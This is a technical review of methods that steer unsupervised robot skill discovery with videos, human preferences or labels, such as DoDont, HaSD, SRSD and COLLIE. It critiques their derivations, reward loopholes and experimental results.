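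## Weighting the reward with examples of good and bad behaviour

Rewarding running more than rolling can steer METRA towards running. A guidance weight is a non-negative number that multiplies the intrinsic reward. For a step with an intrinsic reward of 1, the robot earns 0.9 if the weight is 0.9 and 0.1 if the weight is 0.1. The robot still has to travel in the direction of its skill vector to earn anything, but the amount now also depends on how it travels.

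Kim and colleagues built a method called DoDont that learns this weight from videos. An engineer collects a few videos of wanted behaviour (Do's) and a few of unwanted behaviour (Don'ts), and a network learns to tell them apart. The videos don't need motor commands or reward labels, so in principle a camera is enough to record them.

### Training the classifier

The network is an image classifier that receives two consecutive frames, s and s′. Every pair of frames from a Do video has the label y = 1, and every pair from a Don't video has the label y = 0. Training minimises the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier,

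L = −E[y log p̂(s, s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂(s, s′))],

where p̂(s, s′) is the estimated probability that the pair came from a Do video. For a pair that did come from one, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30.

With equal amounts of both kinds of video, a pair's ideal score is the share of Do pairs among all the pairs that look the same. If a movement is nine times as common in the Do videos as in the others, its ideal score is 0.9. The loss doesn't determine the score of a movement that appears in neither set, so it could be high or low.

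The labels are also coarse. If a video of running begins with a stumble, the frames of the stumble are also labelled as wanted behaviour. Two frames can show which way the robot is moving and how fast, but not whether it has been limping for the last five seconds.

Kim and colleagues train the classifier first and then freeze it while the robot learns its skills. In their simulated locomotion tests, they multiply the classifier's output by 2 to get the weight. A neutral score of 0.5 therefore leaves METRA's reward unchanged, a score near 1 almost doubles it, and a score near 0 almost removes it. The factor of 2 applies to every step, so it doesn't affect which behaviour earns more reward.

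### From distance to multiplier

Distance-maximising methods accept any non-negative function as their distance, so Kim and colleagues first used the classifier's output in that role. The objective is to maximise

E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ p̂(s, s′) for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

METRA allows every step a latent length of up to 1. This version allows a step with a score of 0.9 a latent length of up to 0.9, and a step with a score of 0.1 a length of up to 0.1.

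The drawback, according to Kim and colleagues, is delay. The reward formula doesn't contain p̂, so the videos can influence the robot only after φ has learned to shorten the unwanted steps. Early in training, the robot may get little or no guidance. They therefore took p̂ out of the constraint and put it in the reward:

r = p̂(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1.

This is DoDont's final objective, and it adds only one line to METRA's code. In the published algorithm, the weight appears only in the policy's reward, and φ trains exactly as it does in METRA. So φ still measures how many steps apart two states are, whether the robot ran or rolled between them.

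### Why the two versions are not equivalent

Kim and colleagues present the multiplier as a rewriting of the distance version. Their derivation defines a rescaled latent map,

φ̃(s) = φ(s) / p̂(s, s′),

and substitutes it into the objective. The problem is that φ̃ is supposed to depend only on s, but the right-hand side also depends on the next state. If the robot can go from s to one state with a weight of 1 and to another with a weight of 0.1, then φ̃(s) has to equal both φ(s) and 10φ(s).

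The substitution can also fail along a single path. Suppose φ rises from 10 to 10.5 in a step with a weight of 0.5, and the next step has a weight of 1. The rescaled values are 10/0.5 = 20 and 10.5/1 = 10.5, which differ by 9.5, although the new constraint allows a difference of at most 1. The derivation gets a difference of 1 by dividing both 10 and 10.5 by 0.5. That is consistent only if neighbouring steps have the same weight, but then the weight is constant along the path and can't guide the robot.

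Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) make the same claim in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, where the weight f(s′) comes from a pretrained model and depends only on the state the robot reaches. They define φ̃(s) = φ(s)f(s), which removes the dependence on the next state. But the substitution then turns the weighted reward into

(φ̃(s′) − [f(s′)/f(s)] · φ̃(s))ᵀz,

which matches the distance version only when f(s) and f(s′) are equal. It also requires dividing by f, and their main experiments set f to 0 for unwanted states.

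The difference can be large. For example, suppose two routes lead from state A to state B in two steps each. Each step has a weight of 1 on the good route and 0.1 on the bad route. The skill vector has length 1 and points from φ(A) to φ(B).

| Use of the weight | Most the good route can earn | Most the bad route can earn |
|---|---|---|
| As a distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| As a multiplier | 2 | 0.2 |

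When the weight is a distance, the rewards along either route add up to the latent distance from A to B. The bad route limits that distance to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the good route has the same endpoints, so it can't earn more. Park and colleagues proved this shortest-route limit in the CSD paper. When the weight is a multiplier, A and B can be 2 apart in the latent space, and the robot earns the full 2 on the good route but only 0.2 on the bad one.

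For a legged robot, A and B might be standing positions a few metres apart, with running as the good route and rolling as the bad one. The distance version would give the robot no reason to run, except that a faster route leaves more time to earn reward elsewhere. In practice, training enforces the limit only approximately and only on transitions in the replay buffer, so the effect would probably be weaker than in the example.

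A distance also can't favour one direction over its opposite. Suppose a step to the right has a weight of 0.95 and the step back has a weight of 0.05. The latent distance between the two positions is the same both ways, so it can't exceed the smaller weight, and a step in either direction can earn at most 0.05. If the weights multiply the reward instead, a skill can earn up to 0.95 for the step right and up to 0.05 for the step left.

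The multiplier is therefore a different method, and for this purpose a better one.

### Earning reward without getting anywhere

A drawback of the multiplier is that it can stop METRA's reward from telescoping. Without the multiplier, the rewards for a step forward and a step back cancel out, but they don't cancel when the two steps have different weights.

With the same weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and a skill vector that points to the right, the robot gains 0.95 by stepping right and loses only 0.05 by stepping back, because the weight shrinks losses as well as gains. It ends up where it started with a net reward of 0.90. The robot can do the same with gaits by running forwards with a high weight and rolling back with a low one.

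This example is also constructed. While there is room to continue, going back and forth earns an average of 0.45 per step, compared with 0.95 for going steadily to the right. But if a wall stops the robot after 50 steps of a 200-step episode, the robot has earned 47.5 and can earn another 67.5 by going back and forth for the remaining 150 steps. Under METRA, those 150 steps would earn nothing.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that adding a reward for moving between states doesn't change which policy is best if the added reward is the difference between some function's values at the two states. Without knowing more about the environment, an engineer can't be sure that any other addition leaves the best policy unchanged. METRA's reward has this form, with φ(s)ᵀz as the function, but the weighted reward generally doesn't. The theorem is about additions to an existing task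 reward, so it doesn't prove that DoDont learns bad skills, but it is a reason to check whether skills can collect reward by moving in loops.

Kim and colleagues don't report any loops, and DoDont covered more ground than METRA in their running tests, so back-and-forth movement can't have dominated. But coverage would not reveal a robot that travels a long way and then moves back and forth until the episode ends.

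### Less reward is not a penalty

The weight can't be negative, so it can cancel the reward for a movement but can't penalise it. If rolling has a weight of zero, the robot gets the same reward for rolling as for standing still.

Suppose a busy road takes 10 steps to cross and has a weight of 0, and the safe ground beyond it takes 90 steps to cross and has a weight of 1. A robot that stops at the edge of the road earns no more reward. If it crosses, it earns nothing on the road and then a total of 90 on the safe ground. The weighted reward therefore favours crossing the dangerous road.

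A small positive weight still gives the robot an incentive to enter a hazard. If a skill points into a hazardous area with a weight of 0.05, each step into the area earns 0.05, which is more than the robot earns by standing still. The learning algorithm also rewards some randomness in the robot's actions, and this reward may outweigh such a small gain, but it can't be relied on to keep the robot out.

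Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the robot's alternatives. If it can either run or roll in the same direction, a low weight on rolling creates a strong incentive to run. But weighting gives the robot little or no incentive to stay where it is when every way of following a skill is unsafe.

### Tests on running, hazards and flips

Kim and colleagues tested DoDont on Cheetah (which is much like HalfCheetah), Quadruped and Kitchen. They ran each experiment with four random seeds.

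| Test | Do videos | Don't videos | Policy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 4 of running | 4 of random actions | State |
| Avoiding a hazardous area | 4 of moving right | 4 of moving left | Images |
| Avoiding flips and rolls | 4 of running | 4 of flipping or rolling | State |
| Kitchen tasks | The kitchen recordings in D4RL, a public dataset | 10 of random actions | Images |

The classifier received images in every test, and the two gait tests used a plain floor. *Do's and Don'ts* usually used exactly eight videos, although its abstract claims success with fewer than eight. The Kitchen test used a whole dataset.

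In the running test, DoDont scored higher than METRA on a running reward with both robots. The Quadruped ran upright instead of rolling, and this also took it further. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the learned skills covered all directions, which is the main advantage over copying the videos. The weight influences how the robot moves, while METRA's part of the reward still makes the skills spread out.

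None of the Don't videos in that test showed deliberate rolling. The classifier must still have given rolling a lower score than running, probably because a Quadruped acting at random spends much of its time off its feet and so looks more like a rolling robot than a running one. An engineer can't count on every unwanted movement resembling the Don't videos in this way.

In the hazard test, DoDont's skills mostly stayed on the safe right side of the floor and covered it well, unlike METRA's. However, the videos are ambiguous because they show a direction of travel, while the test measures success by location. If a robot has strayed to the left and is walking back to the right, its direction matches the Do videos but the floor colour beneath it matches the Don't videos. If the classifier relies on the floor, the robot earns very little reward for leaving the hazard.

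In the third test, DoDont learned to run on both robots without the flips and rolls in the Don't videos. SMERL and DGPO, guided by the same classifier, barely moved in any of the locomotion tests. In Kitchen, they completed two or three of the six tasks, and DoDont completed more tasks than METRA.

Kim and colleagues also froze the locomotion skills and trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing a new skill every 50 steps. The controller did better with DoDont's skills than with METRA's.

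### Learning from stored data

The weight can also guide a robot that learns only from recorded data. Kim and colleagues added it to HILP, a relative of METRA that learns this way, and tested the result on four simulated bodies with four tasks each. Two exploration methods, APS and RND, collected the data. After training, the program used a task's reward function to choose a suitable skill without further practice. These are the average scores on Quadruped, with the reported spread.

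| Quadruped task | HILP, APS data | DoDont, APS data | HILP, RND data | DoDont, RND data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 623 ± 149 | 721 ± 30 | 556 ± 101 | 684 ± 16 |
| Run | 411 ± 62 | 489 ± 6 | 393 ± 42 | 494 ± 35 |
| Stand | 797 ± 117 | 965 ± 4 | 810 ± 97 | 859 ± 79 |
| Walk | 605 ± 75 | 568 ± 55 | 542 ± 32 | 753 ± 58 |

DoDont had a higher average than HILP in 26 of the 32 combinations of task and dataset, a lower average in five and the same average in one. Many of the spreads overlap, but the pattern is consistent.

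The comparison with HILP favours DoDont, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the Do videos showed the test tasks and HILP had no such help. They also give the number of videos inconsistently. They describe the experiment as using four Do videos and four Don't videos for each body, but an appendix table lists 12 Do videos per task and the whole exploration dataset as Don'ts.

### Writing the weight by hand

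An engineer who can describe good behaviour in a formula doesn't need videos. Kim and colleagues tested this by multiplying METRA's reward by a hand-written function, rescaled so that it was never negative.

| Test | Hand-written weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The task reward for running | Worked on Cheetah, struggled on Quadruped |
| Hazardous area | 1 on the safe side, 0 on the hazardous side | Best of all the methods |
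| Flips and rolls | Running reward minus a reward for flipping or rolling | Poor on Cheetah |
| Kitchen | Sum of the rewards for the six tasks | Did not learn the tasks well |

The hazard is easy to describe with a rule because the simulator supplies the robot's position, and one comparison shows which side of the boundary the robot is on. A video classifier can at best reproduce that rule, and it adds errors. A rule is probably also better for a real robot that has a reliable map with the forbidden areas marked.

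A gait is harder to describe. On Cheetah, running tips the body back and forth, and Kim and colleagues found that this sometimes triggered the flipping term. Suppose the running reward is 0.6 and the flipping term is 0.5, a difference of 0.1. If the rescaling maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, the weight is 0.55. A robot that neither runs nor flips has a weight of 0.5. A clumsy run therefore gets almost the same weight as no run at all, which gives a robot that is still learning little guidance.

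Kim and colleagues haven't shown that hand-written weights can't produce good gaits. They tested one formula per task, whereas an engineer would normally adjust the formula after watching the robot fail, and a better one might have worked. They are right that adjusting it takes effort, and that this gets harder with several requirements at once.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated some of these tests with three seeds. Hand-written weights gave the best results on hazards with both Cheetah and Quadruped. In the Cheetah flipping test, which used the same subtraction, the robot learned mostly static behaviour.

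### Which parts of DoDont matter

Kim and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to see what each part contributed. They ran three of these tests on Quadruped, with running videos as Do's and random actions as Don'ts.

The number of videos mattered least. With one video of each kind, the robot still learned to run in several directions, even though the running video showed only one direction. But running and random flailing look very different, so it might take more examples to separate two similar gaits, one of which wears out a joint.

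Setting a minimum weight of 0.5 did much more harm. Kim and colleagues did this to test whether rewarding the Do's would be enough without discouraging the Don'ts. Running steps could still have a weight near 1, but even the worst movement had a weight of 0.5. The robot's running score fell early in training, and the robot took a long time to learn to run.

The size of the gap between the weights probably explains this. With a floor of 0.5, a good step gets at most twice the reward of an equally long bad one, compared with 19 times the reward when the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. When rolling is much easier to learn than running, a factor of two may not be enough to make the robot give up a roll that already works.

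The third test used the classifier's output as the distance, and the running score again dropped early. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the delay before the guidance takes effect. This is plausible, but the two versions also reward different behaviour, so the test can't show how much of the difference comes from the delay.

For the last comparison, they returned to the hazard test on Cheetah and added the classifier's output to METRA's reward instead of multiplying by it:

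r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + α · p̂(s, s′).

None of the several values of α tested did as well as multiplication. An example with made-up numbers shows why α is hard to choose. Suppose one skill leads into the hazard, where each step has a METRA reward of 1 and a classifier score of 0.05. Another skill leads towards safe ground, where the score is 0.95. At the starting point, where the robot can stand still, the score is 0.5.

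| Behaviour | Adding, α = 1 | Adding, α = 5 | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the hazard | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Standing at the start | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Travelling over safe ground | 1.95 | 5.75 | 0.95 |
| Standing on safe ground | 0.95 | 4.75 | 0 |

With α = 1, the robot earns more by entering the hazard than by standing at the start. Raising α to 5 reverses this, which gives the robot a reason to stay out. But it then earns 4.75 per step for standing still on safe ground, and travelling raises that by only about a fifth. A robot that hasn't yet learned to travel well may learn to stand still instead.

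Multiplication avoids this because a robot that doesn't move gets no reward, whatever the classifier's score. It also needs less tuning. However, the robot still gets slightly more reward for entering the hazard than for staying at the start, whereas addition makes staying more rewarding when α is large enough. Kim and colleagues accept that addition might work as well with careful tuning.

### What it takes to make the videos

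The method relies on more supervision than the count of eight videos suggests, because the running videos came from experts that had trained on the true task reward for over two million steps. At 20 steps per second, that much training would take a real robot about 28 hours of continuous movement, including the falls before it learned a good gait.

On Quadruped, the hand-written running reward worked poorly as a weight, while videos from an expert trained on a running reward worked well. The videos contain more information than the reward because the expert had already done the difficult exploration and found a high-scoring gait. The experiment therefore shows that examples of a solved task are useful, but it doesn't show that a robot can do without a task reward.

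DoDont is still useful when an expert policy already exists, because it turns footage of the expert's one task into a set of skills that run in many directions. An engineer with one good gait could use the method to get others without designing a reward for each. For a robot that nobody has yet taught to walk, the videos would have to come from somewhere else.

Kim and colleagues say the main limitation is that their classifier was trained on videos of the same simulated robot in the same surroundings, which are rarely available in practice. They suggest using ordinary or generated videos instead, but did not test either. For example, footage of a dog running might help with a four-legged robot, but the classifier would have to ignore differences in body, background and camera angle.

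Videos of unwanted behaviour can also be hard to collect. Flips and falls are easy to record in a simulator, but recording them on a real robot may cause the damage that the method is supposed to prevent. An engineer could record the failures in simulation and the good behaviour on the real robot, but the classifier might then learn to tell simulated videos from real ones.

### A test with images only

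Yang and colleagues tested how much DoDont depends on its set-up. They wrote their own training code for the classifier and gave images of the coloured floor to both the classifier and the policy. They took four Do videos and four Don't videos from robots trained with their own method.

On Cheetah, the robot flipped over in more than 70% of episodes with METRA and more than 35% with DoDont. DoDont roughly halved the flipping while the robot covered about as much ground, but a robot that flips over in more than a third of its episodes is still not safe.

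The classifier was more than 97% accurate on its training videos, but it had learned to recognise the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture. It then gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this shortcut, so they used plain floors for the classifier and state inputs for the policy. The result shows what happens without that precaution, and is not a failed replication of their flipping test.

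The precaution isn't easy to apply outside a simulator, because nobody can render a real robot's movements again with a different floor. If all the good videos come from one room and all the bad ones from another, the classifier can learn to distinguish the rooms instead of the robot's behaviour. It would help to film both kinds of behaviour in the same places, and to test the classifier on new footage with the backgrounds swapped.

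In the hazard test, floor colour is a legitimate clue. DoDont avoided the hazardous area on Quadruped but not on Cheetah, although Kim and colleagues had reported success on Cheetah. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier could tell left from right but gave uncertain scores near the starting point, which they suspect hampered early exploration. Their classifier, videos and number of seeds all differed from those Kim and colleagues used, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

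They also made the training labels less reliable by using a pretrained vision-language model to reassign individual video frames to the Do's or the Don'ts. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 70%, and Cheetah flipped in 50% of episodes. With only eight videos, a few wrong labels make up a large share of the data. The classifier also stays frozen while the robot learns, so its mistakes persist.

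## Steering with people's labels and preferences

DoDont's classifier learns from videos before the robot starts training, so it can misjudge behaviour that the videos don't show. A person who gives feedback on clips of the robot during training can correct these mistakes as they appear. Nobody has to train an expert first, because the clips show the robot's own attempts.

### Comparing two clips or labelling one

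People commonly give this feedback either by watching two short clips and choosing the better one, or by watching a single clip and labelling it good, neutral or bad.

A choice between clips isn't yet a reward, so the program has to learn one from many choices. It trains a reward model r̂, a network that gives every state a score, and adds up the scores over each clip to get a total, R. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then predicts the person's choice:

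P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the state scores total 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is 0.31. If they choose clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the scores of the states in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1.

The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total scores. If each clip has 25 steps, adding 10 to every step's score raises both totals by 250 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore teach the model that one roll is worse than another, but not whether either is acceptable. A label of "bad" gives that information directly. However, a comparison can separate two decent gaits that would both be labelled "good".

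Luan and colleagues chose labels for COLLIE because people often can't tell which of two clips is better. They expect this to be a bigger problem in skill discovery, where the skills may later serve many different tasks.

### Finding preferred regions

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, used comparisons to decide which states the skills should visit. Their method, CDP, builds on EDL, which explores first and then divides the states it has found among the skills. CDP rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the states that reach a threshold β:

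Ŝ = {s : r̂(s) ≥ β}.

A second network, q, divides this preferred region among the skills. The robot then explores with the reward

r = r̂(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(s|z),

where ρ(s) measures how often the robot has visited a state. The score r̂(s) draws the robot towards preferred states, −log ρ(s) favours places it has rarely visited, and log q(s|z) keeps the skills apart. New clips go back to the person, so later questions concentrate on the promising parts of the environment.

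Because of the rescaling, "preferred" is relative to what the robot has done so far. If it has only ever rolled, its best rolls can still score close to 1 and pass the threshold.

In a two-dimensional room with a preferred point in the top right corner, EDL learned skills that spread over the whole room, while CDP's skills all went to the corner. That test assumed full coverage of the room and used the true reward in place of a learned one. In a more realistic test, CDP collected more reward than the exploration method it extends, even when that method also received the learned preference reward.

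In the HalfCheetah experiment, the scripted preference was for moving backwards, but the robot learned no relevant skills when CDP divided up the full state. Hussonnois and colleagues note that skills learned from joint positions and velocities are often static, a problem DIAYN shares. They solved it by replacing the state with the last hidden layer of the reward model, which should capture the features that matter to the person. The robot then moved backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers selected velocity by hand. Preferences can therefore partly replace an engineer's choice of coordinates.

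The threshold β controls how narrow the region is. On HalfCheetah, a low β gave skills that covered only short distances, and a high β gave skills that went further but at similar speeds. Speeds varied most at β = 0.5.

A preferred region specifies where a skill should go but not which route it should take. In later experiments by the same researchers, some CDP skills reached safe goals by crossing hazards.

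### Balancing diversity and alignment

To judge the whole path, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, added the preference score to the reward for every step:

r = α · r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The second term is LSD's distance reward, and the coefficient α sets how much people's preferences count relative to it. The method, HaSD, starts with α at zero because early clips show too little coherent behaviour to be worth comparing. It switches α to a constant once feedback begins.

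The example below shows the effect of α. Each step forward earns a distance reward of 1, and the reward model gives 1 on safe ground and −4 in a hazard.

| α | Crossing the hazard | Travelling over safe ground | Standing on safe ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

With α = 1, the robot loses reward in the hazard, which cannot happen with a non-negative guidance weight. But it also earns reward for standing still on safe ground, as in the additive variant of DoDont. This fits the general pattern Hussonnois and colleagues describe, in which a higher α gives better-aligned but less diverse skills.

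They also warn against a negative α, which they found can produce skills contrary to human values. The reward model still predicts what people dislike, but the minus sign rewards the robot for it. As the top row of the table shows, the robot then receives more reward in the hazard than it would without any feedback. A sign error in the code would cause this.

A good value of α is hard to know in advance, and each trial needs more human feedback. A variant called α-HaSD therefore gives α to the policy as an extra input and draws it at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 during training, so the user can choose the balance after training. The policy performed well with values between the training values, but not with values outside that range.

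In a circular room with four hazards, the researchers trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing among previously learned skills. The controller received a reward only for reaching a goal and had no information about the hazards. The results include two versions of SMERL, one with the true reward and one with a reward learned from preferences.

| Skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
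|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, learned reward | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills had a 44% lower hazard cost than LSD's and reached almost as many goals. Some of the safety therefore carried over to a controller that was given no safety information, though the agent still entered hazards.

The result depends on having a lot of feedback. The listed settings allow 1,280 comparisons in this room. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills were about as poorly aligned as those of LSD, which used no feedback.

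### The hazard room and the push room

Hussonnois and colleagues then tested HaSD in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safety research, with five bodies: a point, a car, a racing car, a four-legged robot called Doggo, and Ant.

The hazard room has four hazardous areas and walls the robot can pass through. The scripted preference favoured distance from the start, with a penalty of 100 per step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall. With the point robot and the racing car, LSD covered a lot of ground but did not avoid the hazards, and HaSD balanced coverage and safety better.

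With the car, Doggo and Ant, LSD learned no relevant skills. The robots it trained barely explored, so they also rarely entered hazards. HaSD then depended mostly on the preference reward, which itself favoured travelling far. For the legged robots, Doggo and Ant, the experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether preferences can restrain a skill discovery method that works.

In the push room, the robot starts in a corner and a box stands in the middle. The scripted preference was for moving the box as far as possible, so this tests usefulness more than safety. With all five robot bodies, HaSD moved the box into more of the small squares that divide the room than LSD did. LSD also ignored objects in the robot-arm experiments. A preference for clips in which the box moves rewards the robot for pushing it, and the distance reward still encourages variety.

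### Naming the behaviour

A single preference score works poorly for several unrelated skills. If people want the robot to run, jump and walk, it isn't clear which clip they should prefer when one shows a good run and the other a good jump. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, instead ask the person to name the behaviour a clip shows or mark the clip as irrelevant.

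Their method, SRSD, has two objectives: the mutual information between states and skills, and the probability that a person would put the behaviour in a relevant category. Part of each skill vector specifies a category, and a classifier learns from the labels to estimate the probability p of that category. The reward is

r = r_explore + r_diverse + w · log p(category of z | s, a).

The exploration and diversity terms come from CIC and a related method. The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as labels arrive. At full weight, the penalty is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. Every category gets an equal share of the skills, so the robot can't satisfy the objective by learning only the easiest behaviour.

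Hussonnois and colleagues argue that category labels require less feedback than comparisons as the number of behaviours grows. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant. A category label then identifies a relevant behaviour half the time, whether there are four categories or 16. A comparison for one preselected category counts as informative only if the first clip belongs to that category and the second doesn't. Under their assumptions, the chance of this is about 11% with four categories and 3% with 16. The argument depends on choosing the category before the clips, and a better way of pairing clips would narrow the gap.

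Their experiments support the general point. In a two-dimensional room with two to 16 target sectors, HaSD covered the sectors much less well when there were four or more, while SRSD covered them all more evenly. On four simulated robots, with 1,400 labels, SRSD's skills were a better starting point for learning new tasks than those of any other method tested. Before the robots trained on the new tasks, SRSD's lead over HaSD was too small to be clear.

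The tests favoured both methods that used feedback, because the relevant categories were the test tasks and the scripted labels came from those tasks' reward functions. A behaviour could also count as relevant without being safe. Backflips, for example, counted as relevant for Cheetah and Hopper, and both robots learned them.

To save labels, SRSD leaves out clips that its classifier marks as irrelevant. When the program picked clips at random, only 2% of Hopper's labels and 15% of Quadruped's went to relevant behaviour. With the filter, the share was above half for every robot. But if the classifier wrongly marks a useful behaviour as irrelevant, the person may never see it or correct the mistake.

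### How COLLIE spreads a few labels

COLLIE (Luan et al., ICML 2026) uses far fewer labels and trains no reward model. It uses METRA's latent map φ, which is trained on all of the robot's experience. COLLIE weights each state according to the labelled states nearest to it.

For a state s, the program finds the latent distance to the nearest bad, neutral and good state: d₀, d₁ and d₂. It then computes

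w(s) = (0·e^(−d₀) + 1·e^(−d₁) + 2·e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

A softmax turns the three distances into shares that add up to 1, and the weight is the average of 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), weighted by those shares. If the distances to bad, neutral and good are 3, 1 and 0.5, the shares are 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59, and the weight is about 1.54. With the bad and good distances swapped, it is about 0.46. The bad state therefore keeps nearly half of METRA's reward, and the good state earns only 3.4 times as much.

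The weights depend strongly on the scale of the latent space. If all the distances are ten times larger, the two weights become 1.99 and 0.007. COLLIE's guidance is therefore gentle where φ maps states close together and almost all-or-nothing where it maps them far apart.

COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by the weight, as DoDont does, so the rewards no longer telescope. Unlike DoDont, it uses the weight of the state the robot leaves, so a step from safe ground into a hole gets the full safe weight. It also uses the weight when training φ, whereas DoDont trains φ exactly as METRA does.

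The program also chooses which clips to show. It draws 50 candidate clips of 20 steps each and selects the five whose states are furthest from those already labelled. On Ant, it does this eight times, for 40 labels in total. Choosing clips at random instead cut safe state coverage from 1,149 to 634 on the Hole task and from 330 to 41 on Range, where the robot must stay inside a circle.

On Ant, the first labels arrive after 2,000 of the 10,000 training rounds. With eight episodes per round, the robot has by then completed 16,000 episodes without guidance, which would be a serious problem on real hardware. Luan and colleagues also increase the weight gradually to avoid sudden changes, but with their chosen setting the increase ends after a fifth of training. On Ant, that is just when the first labels arrive, so the gradual increase has no effect unless it is timed from a later round.

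### COLLIE's tests on hazards and flips

The table gives safe state coverage and, in brackets, the share of visited squares that were safe. Both figures are averages over five runs. The hand-written weight comes from a rule that uses the exact locations of the hazards.

| Task and number of labels | METRA | DoDont, online version | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, North (40) | −1,425.8 (20%) | 1,307.2 (93%) | 1,333.2 (97%) | 1,381.4 (93%) |
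| Ant, Range (40) | −1,247.4 (24%) | −427.6 (37%) | 362.2 (81%) | 620.8 (94%) |
| Ant, Hole (40) | 1,179.0 (75%) | 1,132.2 (83%) | 1,149.2 (91%) | 1,295.6 (99%) |
| HalfCheetah, Right (40) | −8.4 (48%) | 82.8 (87%) | 102.2 (99%) | 97.8 (99%) |
| Quadruped from images, North (100) | −200.8 (21%) | 115.2 (76%) | 128.4 (88%) | 112.6 (80%) |
| Humanoid from images, Hole (100) | 21.6 (82%) | 75.8 (84%) | 80.6 (91%) | 75.2 (91%) |

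COLLIE clearly avoids hazards better than METRA, but its lead over DoDont is large only on Range. Kim and colleagues designed DoDont to use expert videos, but Luan and colleagues had none, so they trained its classifier on the robot's own episodes as they came in. The comparison shows that COLLIE does better than DoDont without expert videos, but not that it would beat DoDont trained on them. COLLIE also scored higher than DIAYN, LSD and DDG (an older classifier-based method) on all six tasks.

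Based on calculations from the averages, METRA's skills entered roughly 600 hazardous squares on Ant's Hole task. COLLIE's entered about 130, but reached about 500 fewer safe squares than METRA's. With only ten labels, COLLIE's coverage fell to 766.

Some of the missing safe squares lie behind the holes. When a skill points at a hole, the best path bends around it and then continues parallel to the skill vector. The agent would earn no extra reward for turning back in behind the hole, so it leaves that area unexplored. More labels wouldn't fill these gaps, because the hand-written weight left them too. Using four-dimensional skills instead of two-dimensional ones in COLLIE didn't fill them either.

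Guidance helped much less in Safety Gym, where a car had to avoid scattered hazards. Even with the hand-written weight, only 37% of the squares the car visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA.

The no-flip test is closer to the problem of unsafe gaits. A HalfCheetah state counted as bad if the body had pitched by more than 90 degrees. With 40 labels, COLLIE scored 215.6, compared with 209.6 for the hand-written weight, 187.2 for METRA, 138.2 for DDG, 71.2 for LSD and 8.8 for DIAYN. COLLIE improved on METRA by only about 15%, because 89% of the ground METRA covered already counted as safe. The measure also suits this task poorly, since one skill may cross a stretch of ground upright and another may cross it upside down.

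Luan and colleagues credit the latent space for much of COLLIE's success. When they replaced METRA's distance with Euclidean distance, the no-flip score fell by 111 points, to 104.2. But even without labels, METRA beats LSD, which uses Euclidean distance, by 116 points on the same task. The drop may therefore come from weaker skill discovery rather than from a poorer spread of the labels.

### What the guarantee covers

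COLLIE comes with a theorem about its labels. If the program assigns each state to the class with the largest share, it makes the same choice as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest labelled state. Luan and colleagues prove that its error rate satisfies

P(error) ≤ 2P* − (3/2)(P*)²,

where P* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If P* is 10%, the bound is 18.5%.

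The proof assumes that the number of labels in each class grows without limit, so it gives no error rate for 40 labels. METRA's skills visited roughly 2,400 squares on Ant's North task, or about 60 for each labelled clip, so a visited state may be far from the nearest labelled one.

It also assumes that the labelled states are independent random samples, but COLLIE picks its clips deliberately, and the 20 states in each clip are consecutive. The scripted labeller also marks a whole clip as bad if any of its states is bad, so some good states are labelled bad.

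The proof also assumes that, as labels accumulate, the nearest labelled state under φ becomes more and more like the state itself. This may not hold if φ leaves something out. Suppose φ records only position, and at some spot the robot is upright 60% of the time and fallen 40%. The best guess from position alone is always "upright", which is wrong 40% of the time, but the bound allows an error rate of 56%.

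### Do neighbours in time share a label when the robot falls?

COLLIE needs a latent space in which nearby states are equally desirable. Luan and colleagues can't train for this directly, so they rely on the observation that successive states are usually equally desirable. METRA's limit already keeps successive states within one latent unit of each other.

A representation φ that places successive states close together does not necessarily distinguish good states from bad ones. If φ mapped every state to the same point, successive states would be as close as possible, but good and bad states would be indistinguishable. METRA's reward prevents this extreme case by spreading states out, but mainly along the directions in which the robot travels.

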